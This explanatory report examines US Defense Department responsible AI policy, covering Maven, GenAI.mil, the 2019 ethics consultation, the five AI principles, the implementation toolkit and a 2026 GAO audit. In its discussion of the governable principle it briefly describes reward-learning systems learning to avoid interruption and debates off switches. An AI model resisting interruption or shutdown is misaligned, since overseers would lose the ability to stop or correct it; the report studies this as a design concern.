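# Responsible AI in defence: how military adoption frameworks treat public input and alignment

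## What responsible AI, public input and alignment mean in a defence ministry

Responsible AI is the US Department of Defense's name for its approach to building and using artificial intelligence (AI) lawfully, ethically and reliably. The Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, as a secondary title under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). NATO and several of its members have their own responsible AI policies. Readers can examine any such policy for who had a say in it and what it requires so that a system does what it should. The second question concerns what AI researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what certain people intend or value.

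The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Department's approach in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes Responsible AI as the way the Department puts its five AI Ethical Principles into practice (AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable). Part of the purpose is to speed up adoption, because trust overcomes hesitancy, according to the Department's 2022 implementation plan. The trust that GAO writes about is that of "warfighters", the people who will use the systems, rather than the public. The official meaning of Responsible AI changed in January 2026.

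### What military AI does today

Maven began in 2017 as a way to get through drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record*, the Department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House subcommittee in May that analysts at the time spent sixteen-hour days watching footage for small anomalies. The programme's main product is now the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-analysis models scan live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and human analysts review the labels. After a user picks a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other forces that could strike it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then orders the strike from the same screen.

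*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) covers a conference where an official said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said there that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. That figure measures pace, and Stanley's written statement gives no matching figure for mistaken strikes. The statement describes targeting times as falling "from days into seconds" on one page and from weeks to hours on the next, perhaps because the two phrases refer to different steps.

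GenAI.mil is a much more ordinary tool, a portal that has given military staff, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chat models since December 2025. Google's Gemini was the first model available. The Department added Grok and ChatGPT in August 2026, and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes this as a push into everyday military work. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) gives an official count of about 1.7 million people who have used the portal, including half a million who use it nearly every day. These counts are rough, since *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher official number a day later.

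Staff mostly use AI for administrative work, such as drafting job descriptions, summarising meetings and building budgets, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. They also use it to draft reports to Congress, which an official said now takes five hours instead of 200. Some uses are closer to combat. Stanley's statement mentions AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) that give staff "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict".

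Target recognition in a weapon applies image analysis at the point where force is used. Software on the weapon compares what its sensor detects with the kinds of object it has learned to recognise, such as a tank or a rocket launcher. GAO examined such uses, and Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, shows weapons projects from the audit for target recognition and for defeating camouflage. An important difference between weapons is who or what selects the target. With many guided missiles, an operator chooses a particular target and the missile finds its own way there. An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that the Department bases this distinction on the human's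 role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. Similar recognition software could therefore be used in either kind of weapon.

The Department's AI officials told GAO that it counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, where a "use" is a specific scenario in which someone employs AI. The total gives some idea of how widely the Department uses AI, but not of how many decisions about force depend on it.

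### From the voter to the operator

American voters elect Congress and the President separately, and both have authority over the Department of Defense. Congress passes the laws that govern it and approves its budget. The President commands the armed forces and appoints the Secretary of Defense with the Senate's consent. The Secretary and Deputy Secretary give orders to programme offices, which buy and manage particular systems. A programme office contracts with a company, which delivers the software to an operator who uses it.

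Maven shows most of these steps. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a "program of record", an approved programme with its own place in the budget, and moved its oversight to the Department's central AI office. According to CSIS, the Department then asked Congress for $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget. Palantir builds the system, and someone in a headquarters uses it by clicking on a yellow box.

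The AI office that now oversees Maven began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was replaced in 2022 by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In November 2026 the Department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office, as Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reported.

The head of the US Defense Department's AI office used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary. According to GAO, the Department placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, which put one more official between the AI chief and the Deputy Secretary.

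Accountability is supposed to run back up the same line. Stanley's appearance before the House subcommittee was one example, and GAO's audit, which a Senate committee had requested, was another. But a voter has little influence on any one system, because a vote for a member of Congress is also a vote on taxes, health care and many other issues, and few voters will have heard of the programme office.

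Companies influence the Department's AI more directly. GAO noted in a review of how agencies buy AI that industry leads AI development and reportedly invested over $250 billion in it in 2024, so a general-purpose model reaches the Department with much of its behaviour already in place. Stanley argues for relying on companies, saying the AI office should harness the private sector rather than try to outspend it, while the Department contributes operational data and the chance to test systems in live conditions, which no company has. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objects that industry leaders are gaining a policymaking role in the purchase, testing and oversight of technologies in which they have a financial stake. Stanley's argument about who should build the models does not answer this objection, which concerns who should judge them.

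Operators have influence too. Maven's engineers worked alongside the system's future users and studied how they made decisions, and Stanley credits much of Maven's success to this. This is stakeholder input, meaning influence by anyone with an interest in a system, including operators, allies, contractors, outside experts and people the system may harm. Democratic input is influence by the public or its elected representatives. A programme can have plenty of stakeholder input with almost no democratic input.

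### Which documents bind whom

Decisions travel down this chain in documents of very different strength.

| Document | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Everyone in the Department, including the Secretary | Congress; a court can strike it down |
| Directive | The Secretary or Deputy Secretary | Everyone in the Department, as a standing rule | The Department's leaders |
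| Memorandum | An official with authority over the recipients | The recipients | The same official, a superior or a successor |
| Statement of principles | The Department's leaders | Nobody in detail, until another document turns it into a requirement | The Department's leaders |

The last row needs a qualification. The Secretary adopted the AI Ethical Principles by memorandum in February 2020, so formally they have the force of a memorandum. But a programme manager cannot tell from a word like "equitable" what would count as a breach. Principles gain force when a more binding document incorporates them, as the Department's directive on autonomy in weapons does by making consistency with the principles a condition for using AI in the weapons it covers.

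The Department can change its own directive. The directive calls for senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary may waive that review in case of "urgent military need". Congress has passed laws that require the Department to report changes and waivers but do not require it to keep the rule. The Secretary must now tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and must also notify Congress of waivers, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

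In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy as a memorandum. It created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On paper at least, this makes safeguards that exist only in a directive or a plan easier to remove, while those in statute are unaffected.

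None of these documents binds a private company the way a contract does. If the Department wants a supplier to hand over test results or give it rights in the data, it has to write that into the contract. GAO found that the Department and three other agencies were not prepared to share lessons from buying AI because their policies did not require anyone to collect them. Useful contract terms can be lost as a result.

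### Aligned with whom?

Calling a military system "aligned" means little without specifying whose intentions or values it follows. There are at least four candidates. The operator's instruction is what the person at the controls tells the system to do. The commander's intent is the purpose of the operation, which officers state so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan fails. The law of war is the treaties and custom that limit whom armed forces may attack and how. The public's values are what citizens would accept being done in their name.

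Suppose a brigade has to cross a river by the only bridge nearby. The enemy has rocket launchers in the town on the far bank. An operator marks an area on a map and instructs an armed drone to destroy any launcher it finds there. The drone's software recognises a launcher on the bridge.

Suppose an operator instructs a drone to strike a launcher. The commander wants the launcher gone only so that the brigade can cross a bridge, but the strike would wreck the bridge. The drone would fire if it followed the operator's instruction, but would hold fire and report back if it followed the commander's intent.

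Now the launcher drives off the bridge and stops in the courtyard of an apartment block. Instruction and intent both favour a strike. The law of war adds a test of proportionality. The launcher is a lawful target, but the attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If forty families are at home, the strike may well fail that test. But with three people in the building and a whole brigade exposed to rocket fire, a military lawyer could approve it. Citizens of the attacking country might still reject the strike, because of the three people or because no human looked at the courtyard before the drone fired. The public's values are not always stricter than the law, though, since after a massacre much of a country may want attacks that the law forbids.

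The directive on weapon autonomy combines the first two candidates, the commander's intentions and the operator's. A weapon must complete its engagements in a way "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. In the bridge example, the two intentions differ, and asking the operator helps only if the operator knows why the bridge matters. The directive leaves legality to people, who must determine that they are using the weapon in accordance with the law of war. An AI agent that advises staff on that law complicates this arrangement somewhat, because a model may then shape the human judgement that is meant to check the machine.

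The four candidates also differ in how well anyone can test for them. Test and evaluation, the process of checking that a system meets its stated requirements, works best for the operator's instruction. Testers can put a launcher and a school bus on a range and count how often the software picks the right one. The commander's intent is harder to test for because it depends on facts the software may not have, and proportionality is harder because it is a judgement on which competent lawyers disagree. Testers could not check for the public's values until someone wrote them into a requirement, and it is hard to say who has the standing to do that.

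### Four degrees of public input

The public can have more or less say in military AI. The lowest degree is being told what officials are doing, and even this is patchy. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but the Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI. FedScoop reported that the government's public tally for 2025 has about 3,600 uses and leaves the Department out. The figure of 378 became public because auditors asked. After the AI office changed its name, outside experts urged it to share as much as its predecessor had, according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

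The case for keeping technical details secret is strong, because an enemy who knew what a weapon's software looks for would also know what to disguise. It is much weaker for withholding the number of systems, the rules that govern them or audit results. The Brennan Center complains of "minimal transparency" across the military's use of AI in warfighting.

Consultation goes a step further by asking people for their views before officials decide. Officials remain free to ignore the answers, so its worth depends on who takes part and whether anything changes as a result. The Department consulted the public in 2019, before it adopted its principles.

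The public is represented when elected politicians decide on its behalf. This is the usual form of democratic control over armed forces, and it can constrain the Department, which needs money from Congress for its planned network of AI data centres. It also has a weakness particular to defence, because members of the defence committees, which receive notices of changes to the weapons directive, may know things they cannot tell voters. Congress also relies on what the Department reports to it, in documents that staff now partly draft with GenAI.mil.

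The highest degree of public input is deciding, where the public's choice settles the matter, as in a binding referendum. The United States holds no national referendums, so this option is only theoretical for federal defence policy.

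## The 2019 public consultation and the Pentagon's five AI principles

The Department's 2019 consultation followed a dispute over Project Maven. In the spring of 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop helping the military analyse drone video. VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* recounts that Google pledged to end its part in the project and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out building autonomous weapons. Officials thought the protesters had misjudged Maven. Charles Allen, a lawyer for the Department, argued that better image analysis would help commanders identify civilians and so reduce harm to them.

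In July 2018 the Department asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside panel that advises the Secretary, to propose ethical principles for AI. The Board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google and still advised its parent company. Another member was a Google vice-president, and Inside Defense described the panel as largely private-sector technology executives. The Board therefore had close ties to Google's management rather than to its protesting staff.

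The Board gave a broader motive than Maven. According to the supporting volume of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the Department's ties with universities and companies had weakened over thirty years, and repairing them would require the Department to be open about its values. Through the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress had also given the Department's AI chief a duty to help develop ethical policies, and the Board saw its own work as supporting that mandate.

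### Who took part

The Board planned visits to three universities, each with a closed round table for invited experts and a listening session open to anyone. Advisory committees must announce public meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but the shutdown of January 2019 had closed the office that publishes it. The Board therefore cancelled the public session at Harvard and met only the experts there. It held the other two listening sessions at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 14 March and at Stanford on 25 April.

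Notices in the Federal Register (2019) allowed each speaker up to five minutes, announced a livestream and invited written statements. By VentureBeat's count, about two dozen people spoke at Stanford, including professors, military contractors, veterans and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Board received almost 200 pages of public comments in all.

Experts had more time and a more private setting. The Board said it had sought people from different disciplines and with different attitudes towards the Department, and its list of 38 named round-table participants supports this. They included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI, now head of Anthropic), a retired general, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Board also interviewed 33 named people, one of whom had attended a round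 table. Judging by their affiliations, none of those named represented a country where US forces were then fighting. The Red Cross probably came closest to representing civilians there.

Inside the Department, a working group from about 25 organisations met monthly, with officials from partner countries. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians then "cross-examined" the draft for problems it might cause in operations. Having a draft gave them an important advantage over the public. The speakers at the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford listening sessions had no text to criticise, because the Board and Heather Roff, the outside expert who wrote the document with its members, began drafting only after the sessions.

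The Defense Innovation Board voted on the principles at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. According to its *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019), members spent half an hour on the principles, much of it on whether AI systems need an off switch, and approved them unanimously. Public comments came twenty minutes after the vote. Speakers had two minutes each, and the rules did not allow members to reply. Most comments concerned other matters, such as cloud computing and the withdrawal from Syria, although one person asked how to avoid racial bias in facial recognition.

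### Five principles, in two versions

Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in February 2020, after the Department had revised the Board's wording.

| Principle | The Board's proposal, October 2019 | The Department's text, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" should exercise appropriate levels of judgement and remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems | Department personnel will exercise appropriate levels of "judgment and care" and remain responsible for development, deployment and use |
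| Equitable | The Department should take deliberate steps to "avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people, in combat or non-combat systems | The Department will take deliberate steps to "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, with transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation | "Relevant personnel" will have this understanding, with the same transparency |
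| Reliable | Each system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and the Department should test its safety, security and robustness there throughout its life | Each system will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the Department will test its safety, security and effectiveness in them throughout its life |
| Governable | Systems should fulfil their intended function, detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if they show "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | Systems will fulfil their intended function, detect and avoid "unintended consequences", and allow the Department to "disengage or deactivate" them if they show "unintended behavior" |

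The Defense Innovation Board explained in its supporting volume what each principle would mean in practice. It divided responsibility into three layers: the people who design, buy and test a system, the commanders and operators who use it in war, and the courts and governments that deal with violations afterwards. A commander can answer for a decision only if she understood what the system was likely to do, so engineers have to give her enough information about its behaviour and leave her real options, including backing out. This is difficult when two opposing AI systems react to each other faster than people can. The Board suggested a military version of the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices cross a threshold. It might cap the force a system can use, or require further authorisation before the system uses more.

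The Board chose the word "equitable" rather than "fair" because the Department does not want its fights to be fair. The Board expected the principle to matter more in office work than in combat. For example, software trained on past promotions may reproduce old prejudices, so engineers should check where the data came from, and staff should be able to dispute the result. A targeting system, however, should be biased towards enemy combatants and away from civilians.

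To make a system traceable, engineers keep records. The Board recommended "datasheets", in which a dataset's maker notes how and when the data was collected, what assumptions were made and what the data is suitable for. Once the system is deployed, logs should show who used it and for what purpose. Engineers can also test it periodically with hypothetical cases to see whether its answers have drifted. A small device on the front line may lack the storage for a full record, and the Board left that trade-off to further research.

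Reliability starts with a written statement of what the system is for and where it is meant to work. Testers then check it under those conditions. The Board said that traditional methods are insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment, and that adequately testing several AI systems working together "may in fact be impossible".

For the last principle, engineers list the ways a system could fail and build in a way to stop it. A system that learns from rewards can be hard to stop, because it may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward. The Board cited work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that some learning agents can still learn to behave optimally when operators interrupt them. The Board also wanted systems to detect when they have left their domain of use, and then either ask a human for guidance or halt.

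All of this concerns alignment with the people who build and use the system, and "unintended" in the fifth principle means unintended by them. A weapon that did exactly what its commanders intended could satisfy the principle even if most citizens found the result abhorrent. The Board would probably reply that the gap between commanders' intentions and public values is small, because it held that the Department's ethical framework already reflects the values of the American people. The consultation did not test that assumption.

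### What the Department changed

GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles* called the two lists "just about identical". The headings are, but the wording beneath them changed in several places, and not always in the same direction.

Replacing "should" with "will" throughout made the text firmer. The requirement to understand a system now covers "relevant personnel", which can include operators as well as engineers. The change from "avoid" to "minimize" bias may make the text more realistic, though it looks like a retreat. The Board itself held that every system has some bias built in through the choice of data and measures.

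The loss of "outcomes" seems more serious. The Board's wording would have kept people responsible for what an AI system brought about, while the Department's keeps them responsible for developing, deploying and using it. The law of war still applies to commanders, so the change creates no legal immunity. But it makes it easier for someone to accept responsibility for deciding to use a system while disowning what the system then did.

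The off-switch clause has the best-documented history of any part of the principles. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, an earlier draft called for systems able to "disengage or deactivate" when they misbehaved. Some Board members argued that this left too much to chance, and the Board added the words "human or automated". The final wording therefore requires an off switch but does not require that a human operate it. Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* reported that one member, the computer scientist Danny Hillis, wanted a reliable switch that either a person or the system itself could trigger. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* notes that a system slow enough for a human to interrupt may be too slow to be useful.

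Four months later the Department removed the added words. Its text requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system but does not specify whether a person must have that ability. The Department also removed the word "escalatory," the principles' only explicit reference to AI making a conflict worse. Speakers at Stanford had raised the danger of unintentional war. The Department made these revisions internally, after the public part of the process had ended, so the Board's records do not explain them.

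### Looking for the public in the text

*Comments for DIB meeting* (2019), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, is the easiest submission to compare with the final principles because it makes 11 numbered recommendations. Some seem to have succeeded, but the Board had other sources for the similar wording. The Institute asked the Department to preserve "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the first principle has a very similar phrase. That phrase comes from the Department's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which both the Institute and the Board cite. The Institute also wanted people to be able to find out why a system had caused harm, which is close to traceability. The Board says it chose the term "traceable" to match the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

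The Institute's more demanding proposals do not appear in the five principles or in the Board's twelve accompanying recommendations, though the Board did propose classifying AI uses by risk. The Institute wanted the Department to identify unacceptable uses of AI, give an independent body the power to request reviews of its guidance, and keep a central inventory of AI systems that inspectors and Congress could examine. Such an inventory might have let Congress learn how many uses of AI the Department had without needing auditors.

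Another proposal was for tests designed to provoke a bad decision. Enemy fighters sometimes fire rockets from schools, so testers would present a targeting system with such a case and try to make it recommend a strike that would kill too many civilians. The Board's supporting volume mentions "adaptive red teaming", the general name for attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, but doesn't describe a test this specific. The Institute also asked for tests of "alignment with human preferences", without specifying which humans' preferences it meant.

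The closest match is a spoken comment by Herb Lin, a Stanford professor, who told the Board in April that an AI system should sometimes admit that it has no idea what it is doing. The supporting volume has a passage on how AI systems "need to know when they do not know something". Lin may well have prompted it, but AI researchers had been making the same point for years. The passage is also part of the explanation of the fifth principle, not the principle itself.

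The influence of experts is easier to trace. The claim that not all bias is bad rests on a paper by David Danks and Alex London. Danks attended one of the Board's round tables, and the Board interviewed London. The Board's layered account of responsibility draws on earlier work by Roff, who was also writing the document. But not every expert proposal was adopted. In *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, the philosopher Lazar proposed that the Department adopt AI only where the benefits clearly justify the moral risks and no less risky alternative would achieve something comparable. Lazar also attended a round table, but the five principles include no such test.

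Some of the comments came from organisations with ties to the project. MITRE, a defence research organisation, had a place in the internal working group, and the Board thanked it for its support. In *MITRE Statement to the Defense Innovation Board's Project on AI Principles*, Niewood (2019) argued that AI does not fundamentally change how armed forces use advanced weapons. Torpedoes already search for targets by sound, and many air-to-air missiles find their own aimpoint after launch, so the ethical decision has long been the decision to fire. The Board reasoned similarly in a footnote on the off switch, warning that a stricter rule for AI than for existing weapons "could constrain the Department". Niewood conceded that AI may make a weapon harder to test and its decisions harder to see, problems that the third and fourth principles address.

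No phrase in the five principles clearly comes from a comment by the general public. Comments may still have affected what the Board emphasised, but its documents do not link submissions to edits, so any such influence would not be visible. On a scale from being informed to making the decision, this was fairly weak consultation. The public commented before there was a draft and again after the vote. The public was also two steps from the decision, because the Board could only advise the Department, which then rewrote the advice.

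### Too general to fail?

Critics can find support in the Board's own words. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the shorter document that its members approved, includes an assurance that the principles are not designed to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Merel Ekelhof, who worked on policy in the Department's AI office, later wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that nobody should see them as rules or constraints that hinder adoption. If so, it is hard to see what the public could have gained by taking part. During the consultation, Lazar had similarly warned that a principle that applies only "to the extent feasible given the circumstances" may not be a principle at all. Board members' stated aims also sound more like explaining than listening. Michael McQuade, who led the project for the Board, spoke of needing to give the public "clarity" about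 how the Department should use AI, as C4ISRNET's *Will the Pentagon adopt these five AI principles* (2019) reported.

The Department's best reply is that nobody had done this before. Its head of AI assurance, Jane Pinelis, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'* that the US military was the first in the world to adopt ethical standards for AI. The Department also let opponents of autonomous weapons into the round tables and published transcripts of the public sessions. Some of that openness was a legal duty, as the cancelled session at Harvard shows, but inviting the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was a choice. The principles' generality can also be defended, because the same five have to cover a missile and a promotions database, and any numerical threshold strict enough for the missile would be absurd for the database.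 The Board dealt with this by making the level of assurance depend on what is at stake.

The criticism that the principles are too general to fail is true of some of them. It is hard to imagine a programme manager admitting to an inappropriate level of judgement, or to having taken no deliberate steps against bias. But an outsider could check whether a system meets the fourth and fifth principles. It fails the fourth if its makers never wrote down what it is for, and the fifth if nobody can switch it off.

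Contracts can make the vaguer principles easier to test. In March 2020 the Department's AI office, then called JAIC, listed the principles as "applicable standards" in a call for bids on warfighting software. Bidders had to document how they had dealt with the issues the principles raise, according to JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles*. This requirement sets no performance standard, but a bidder can fail to meet it. The office's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, called writing the principles "the easy part". CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) had made much the same point before the Department adopted them, calling the Board's list a milestone worth celebrating and implementation the real challenge. The Department published an implementation plan in 2022.

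### The Board and the principles since 2020

Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the Board in 2021, along with the Department's other advisory committees, and it returned the following year under Michael Bloomberg. By early 2026 the Department had moved to merge it with the older Defense Science Board in a new committee.

The principles have lasted better, at least formally. The weapons directive still relies on them, and auditors still treated them as the Department's principles in October 2026. But they seem less prominent now. The Department of Defense labels its web page on the 2019 vote as historical and possibly out of date, though this may just be routine archiving. The January 2026 strategy matters more than that label, because it redefined "responsible AI" without a consultation like the one in 2019.

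## The 2022 implementation plan and what auditors found

Fifteen months after the Department adopted its five principles, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks told the armed forces how to put them into practice. Her memorandum of 26 May 2021 named six "foundational tenets", which are areas of work, such as training staff and testing software, rather than further ethical principles.

| Tenet | What the Department set out to do |
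|---|---|
| Governance | Give each part of the Department, and the Department as a whole, a structure for overseeing AI |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, and test systems in a way that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the software's confidence and feedback from users |
| Product and acquisition life cycle | Manage risk throughout a system's life, with shared tools and guidance for building and buying AI |
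| Requirements validation | Write responsible AI into the official statement of what a new system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with allies, universities and companies, and promote international norms |
| Workforce | Recruit, train and keep people who understand the technology and the principles |

In June 2022 the Department published the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway). It divides the tenets into 64 "lines of effort", each assigned to particular offices. These tasks vary greatly in size. Officials told GAO that one of the first they finished was for each component (a military service, agency or command) to appoint or hire a Responsible AI lead, which is much easier than changing how the whole Department tests software.

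Under the Pathway, the AI office writes guidance and policy through its Responsible AI Division, and the components carry out most of the work on systems. A Responsible AI Working Council brings together staff from across the Department. Officials call the arrangement "federated", and it suits an organisation in which the Marine Corps and a mapping agency use AI for very different things. But the Department left the components to find their own people and resources, so each had to weigh responsible AI against everything else it wanted to pay for.

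### An invented project, from requirement to monitoring

The AI office released a voluntary Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023 to help project teams apply the principles. Akin Gump's *Department of Defense Releases AI Toolkit* (2023) describes the toolkit's core, a six-step assessment called SHIELD. The letters stand for set foundations, hone operationalisations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect via continuous monitoring. Teams work through the assessment questions online. In a keynote on the toolkit, Johnson (2025) showed that users can filter the questions by role, and that a "rapid deployment" version displays only the most essential ones.

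Suppose an Army programme office wants software that finds rocket launchers in drone video. It first writes down what the software must do. Under the requirements tenet, this document should cover responsible AI as well as speed and range. In the toolkit's first step, the team lists the laws, policies and principles that apply, along with its own specific worries, such as the software mistaking a crane lorry for a launcher. In the second step, the team turns each worry into something it can measure.

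This is hard because software can meet strict limits and still produce mostly false alerts when launchers are rare. Suppose the office requires the software to find 95 per cent of launchers and to flag no more than 1 per cent of other vehicles. If the drone films 2,000 vehicles and only five are launchers, the software could flag about five launchers and 20 other vehicles, so four out of five alerts would be wrong. An office that worries about lorry drivers, or about analysts who learn to ignore alerts, would do better to limit the share of alerts that are false, given the traffic it expects the drone to film.

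The office then buys the software from a company. In the Pathway, the Department planned standard contract language for such purchases. It would cover independent government tests, documentation, monitoring, rights in data and a remedy if a product cannot be used in line with the principles. Buyers could also use guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Department. The unit developed these guidelines by trying out ways to apply the principles in several of its own AI prototypes, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review*.

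The invented office might ask the supplier for a data card, similar to the datasheets the Board had recommended, and a model card, which describes what a model can and cannot do. A data card could reveal, for example, that very few of the training images show launchers in snow. The supplier may refuse to provide either card, and the office cannot compel it to unless the contract requires disclosure. An Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency in their data, algorithms or model characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

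Testers next run the software on video that the supplier has never seen. Because the warfighter trust tenet calls for measures of confidence, they also check whether the software is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence. If false alerts cluster in snow, the team could either have the supplier retrain the software on more winter video or bar operators from using the software in snow. The team then returns to its original list and checks whether each concern has been resolved.

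The toolkit links to about 70 open-source tools for jobs like these. The Department offers them as illustrations in its *RAI Tools List* and warns that listing a tool does not mean it is approved. A team must still take each one through the normal approval process before using it.

When the software reaches a unit, operators need to learn what an alert means and where the software is unreliable. The team also logs who approved the restriction on snow, and on what evidence. Secrecy can make this harder, because military video and the details of a targeting system are often classified. The AI office, then known as CDAO, provides the toolkit at two security levels, IL2 and IL5, both for unclassified information. This is consistent with a Marine Corps respondent's complaint to GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment.

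Six months later, the enemy starts covering its launchers with new netting. The software begins to miss them, and the people watching the screen can't see what it has missed. Continuous monitoring, the last step in the toolkit, is meant to detect this decline. Someone has to save a sample of the video, check it by hand and compare the results with the software's alerts, and an official needs the authority to withdraw the software. The office should settle much of this when it writes its requirements, because adding a way to record and send back video is expensive after the drone is built.

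A team could skip the toolkit without breaking any rule. The Department would still catch some omissions, because it tests weapons regardless and its directive on weapon autonomy requires senior officials to review certain systems. But that review generally doesn't cover software that only proposes targets to a human analyst, even though the analyst's decision may depend on it.

### Whom the documents count as stakeholders

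CDAO lists the users of the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* as programme managers, AI developers, acquisition teams, legal and compliance staff, and end users. A guide to the toolkit mentions a longer list of stakeholders and "personas", which the Department adapted from its framework for the cyber workforce. A framework of jobs is useful for deciding who should answer which question, but it is poorly suited to identifying people outside the project who could be harmed by its mistakes.

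The wider plan does include some outsiders. The ecosystem tenet covers allies, universities and companies, and Akin Gump notes that academic and industry experts helped create the toolkit. The Defense Innovation Unit also drew on good practice from non-profit organisations. All of this is stakeholder input, mainly from people with technical or professional expertise.

Despite its faults, the 2019 consultation gave citizens a chance to express their views. In the 2021 memorandum, the Department of Defense instead treated the public as an audience to reassure. It wanted a trusted system of AI development that "builds confidence with end-users, warfighters, and the American public" (Department of Defense, 2021). That confidence could be well founded, but it gives citizens no influence over the systems.

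People at risk of harm appear only as subjects of analysis. CDAO's *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists harms analyses and algorithmic impact assessments as types of tool a team might use. For the launcher software, a careful team would record what could happen to the driver of the crane lorry. No one on CDAO's list of users has the job of speaking for him, though a good lawyer or tester may do so.

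This is defensible, because an army cannot hold hearings in a town it may one day have to attack, and a low rate of false alerts would protect the driver better than an invitation to comment. But the Department could, without holding public hearings, show an unclassified summary of a system's likely errors to organisations that investigate civilian deaths. It had already invited the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to its round tables in 2019.

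CDAO's checklist, *Responsible AI*, has offices ask themselves how they engage stakeholders "to promote transparency and ethical oversight", but an office could answer by naming its own staff. The toolkit's questions are online, so the public can learn how the Department wants its teams to think about risk. The teams' answers would be much more informative, but they are not published with the questions.

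### The audit of October 2026

In an audit from September 2024 to October 2026, GAO examined how far the plan had reached actual projects. It surveyed ten components about one use of AI each. Five were armed services (the Army, Marine Corps, Navy, Space Force and Air Force), two were commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command), and three were agencies (the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO's descriptions of the ten uses were current through March 2026.

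Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets. The systems were not necessarily unsafe or unlawful. Their requirements may predate 2021, or may include a good limit on errors that nobody connected to the tenets. But the hypothetical Army office would have set its limit on false alerts in the requirements, and if a limit is missing there, testers have no agreed standard for failing the software.

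Of the ten respondents, seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and three did not know. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told Eisner that some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses the three who did not know. A team can reasonably wait to choose who will check the data, but it should know fairly early whether the system will have to record any.

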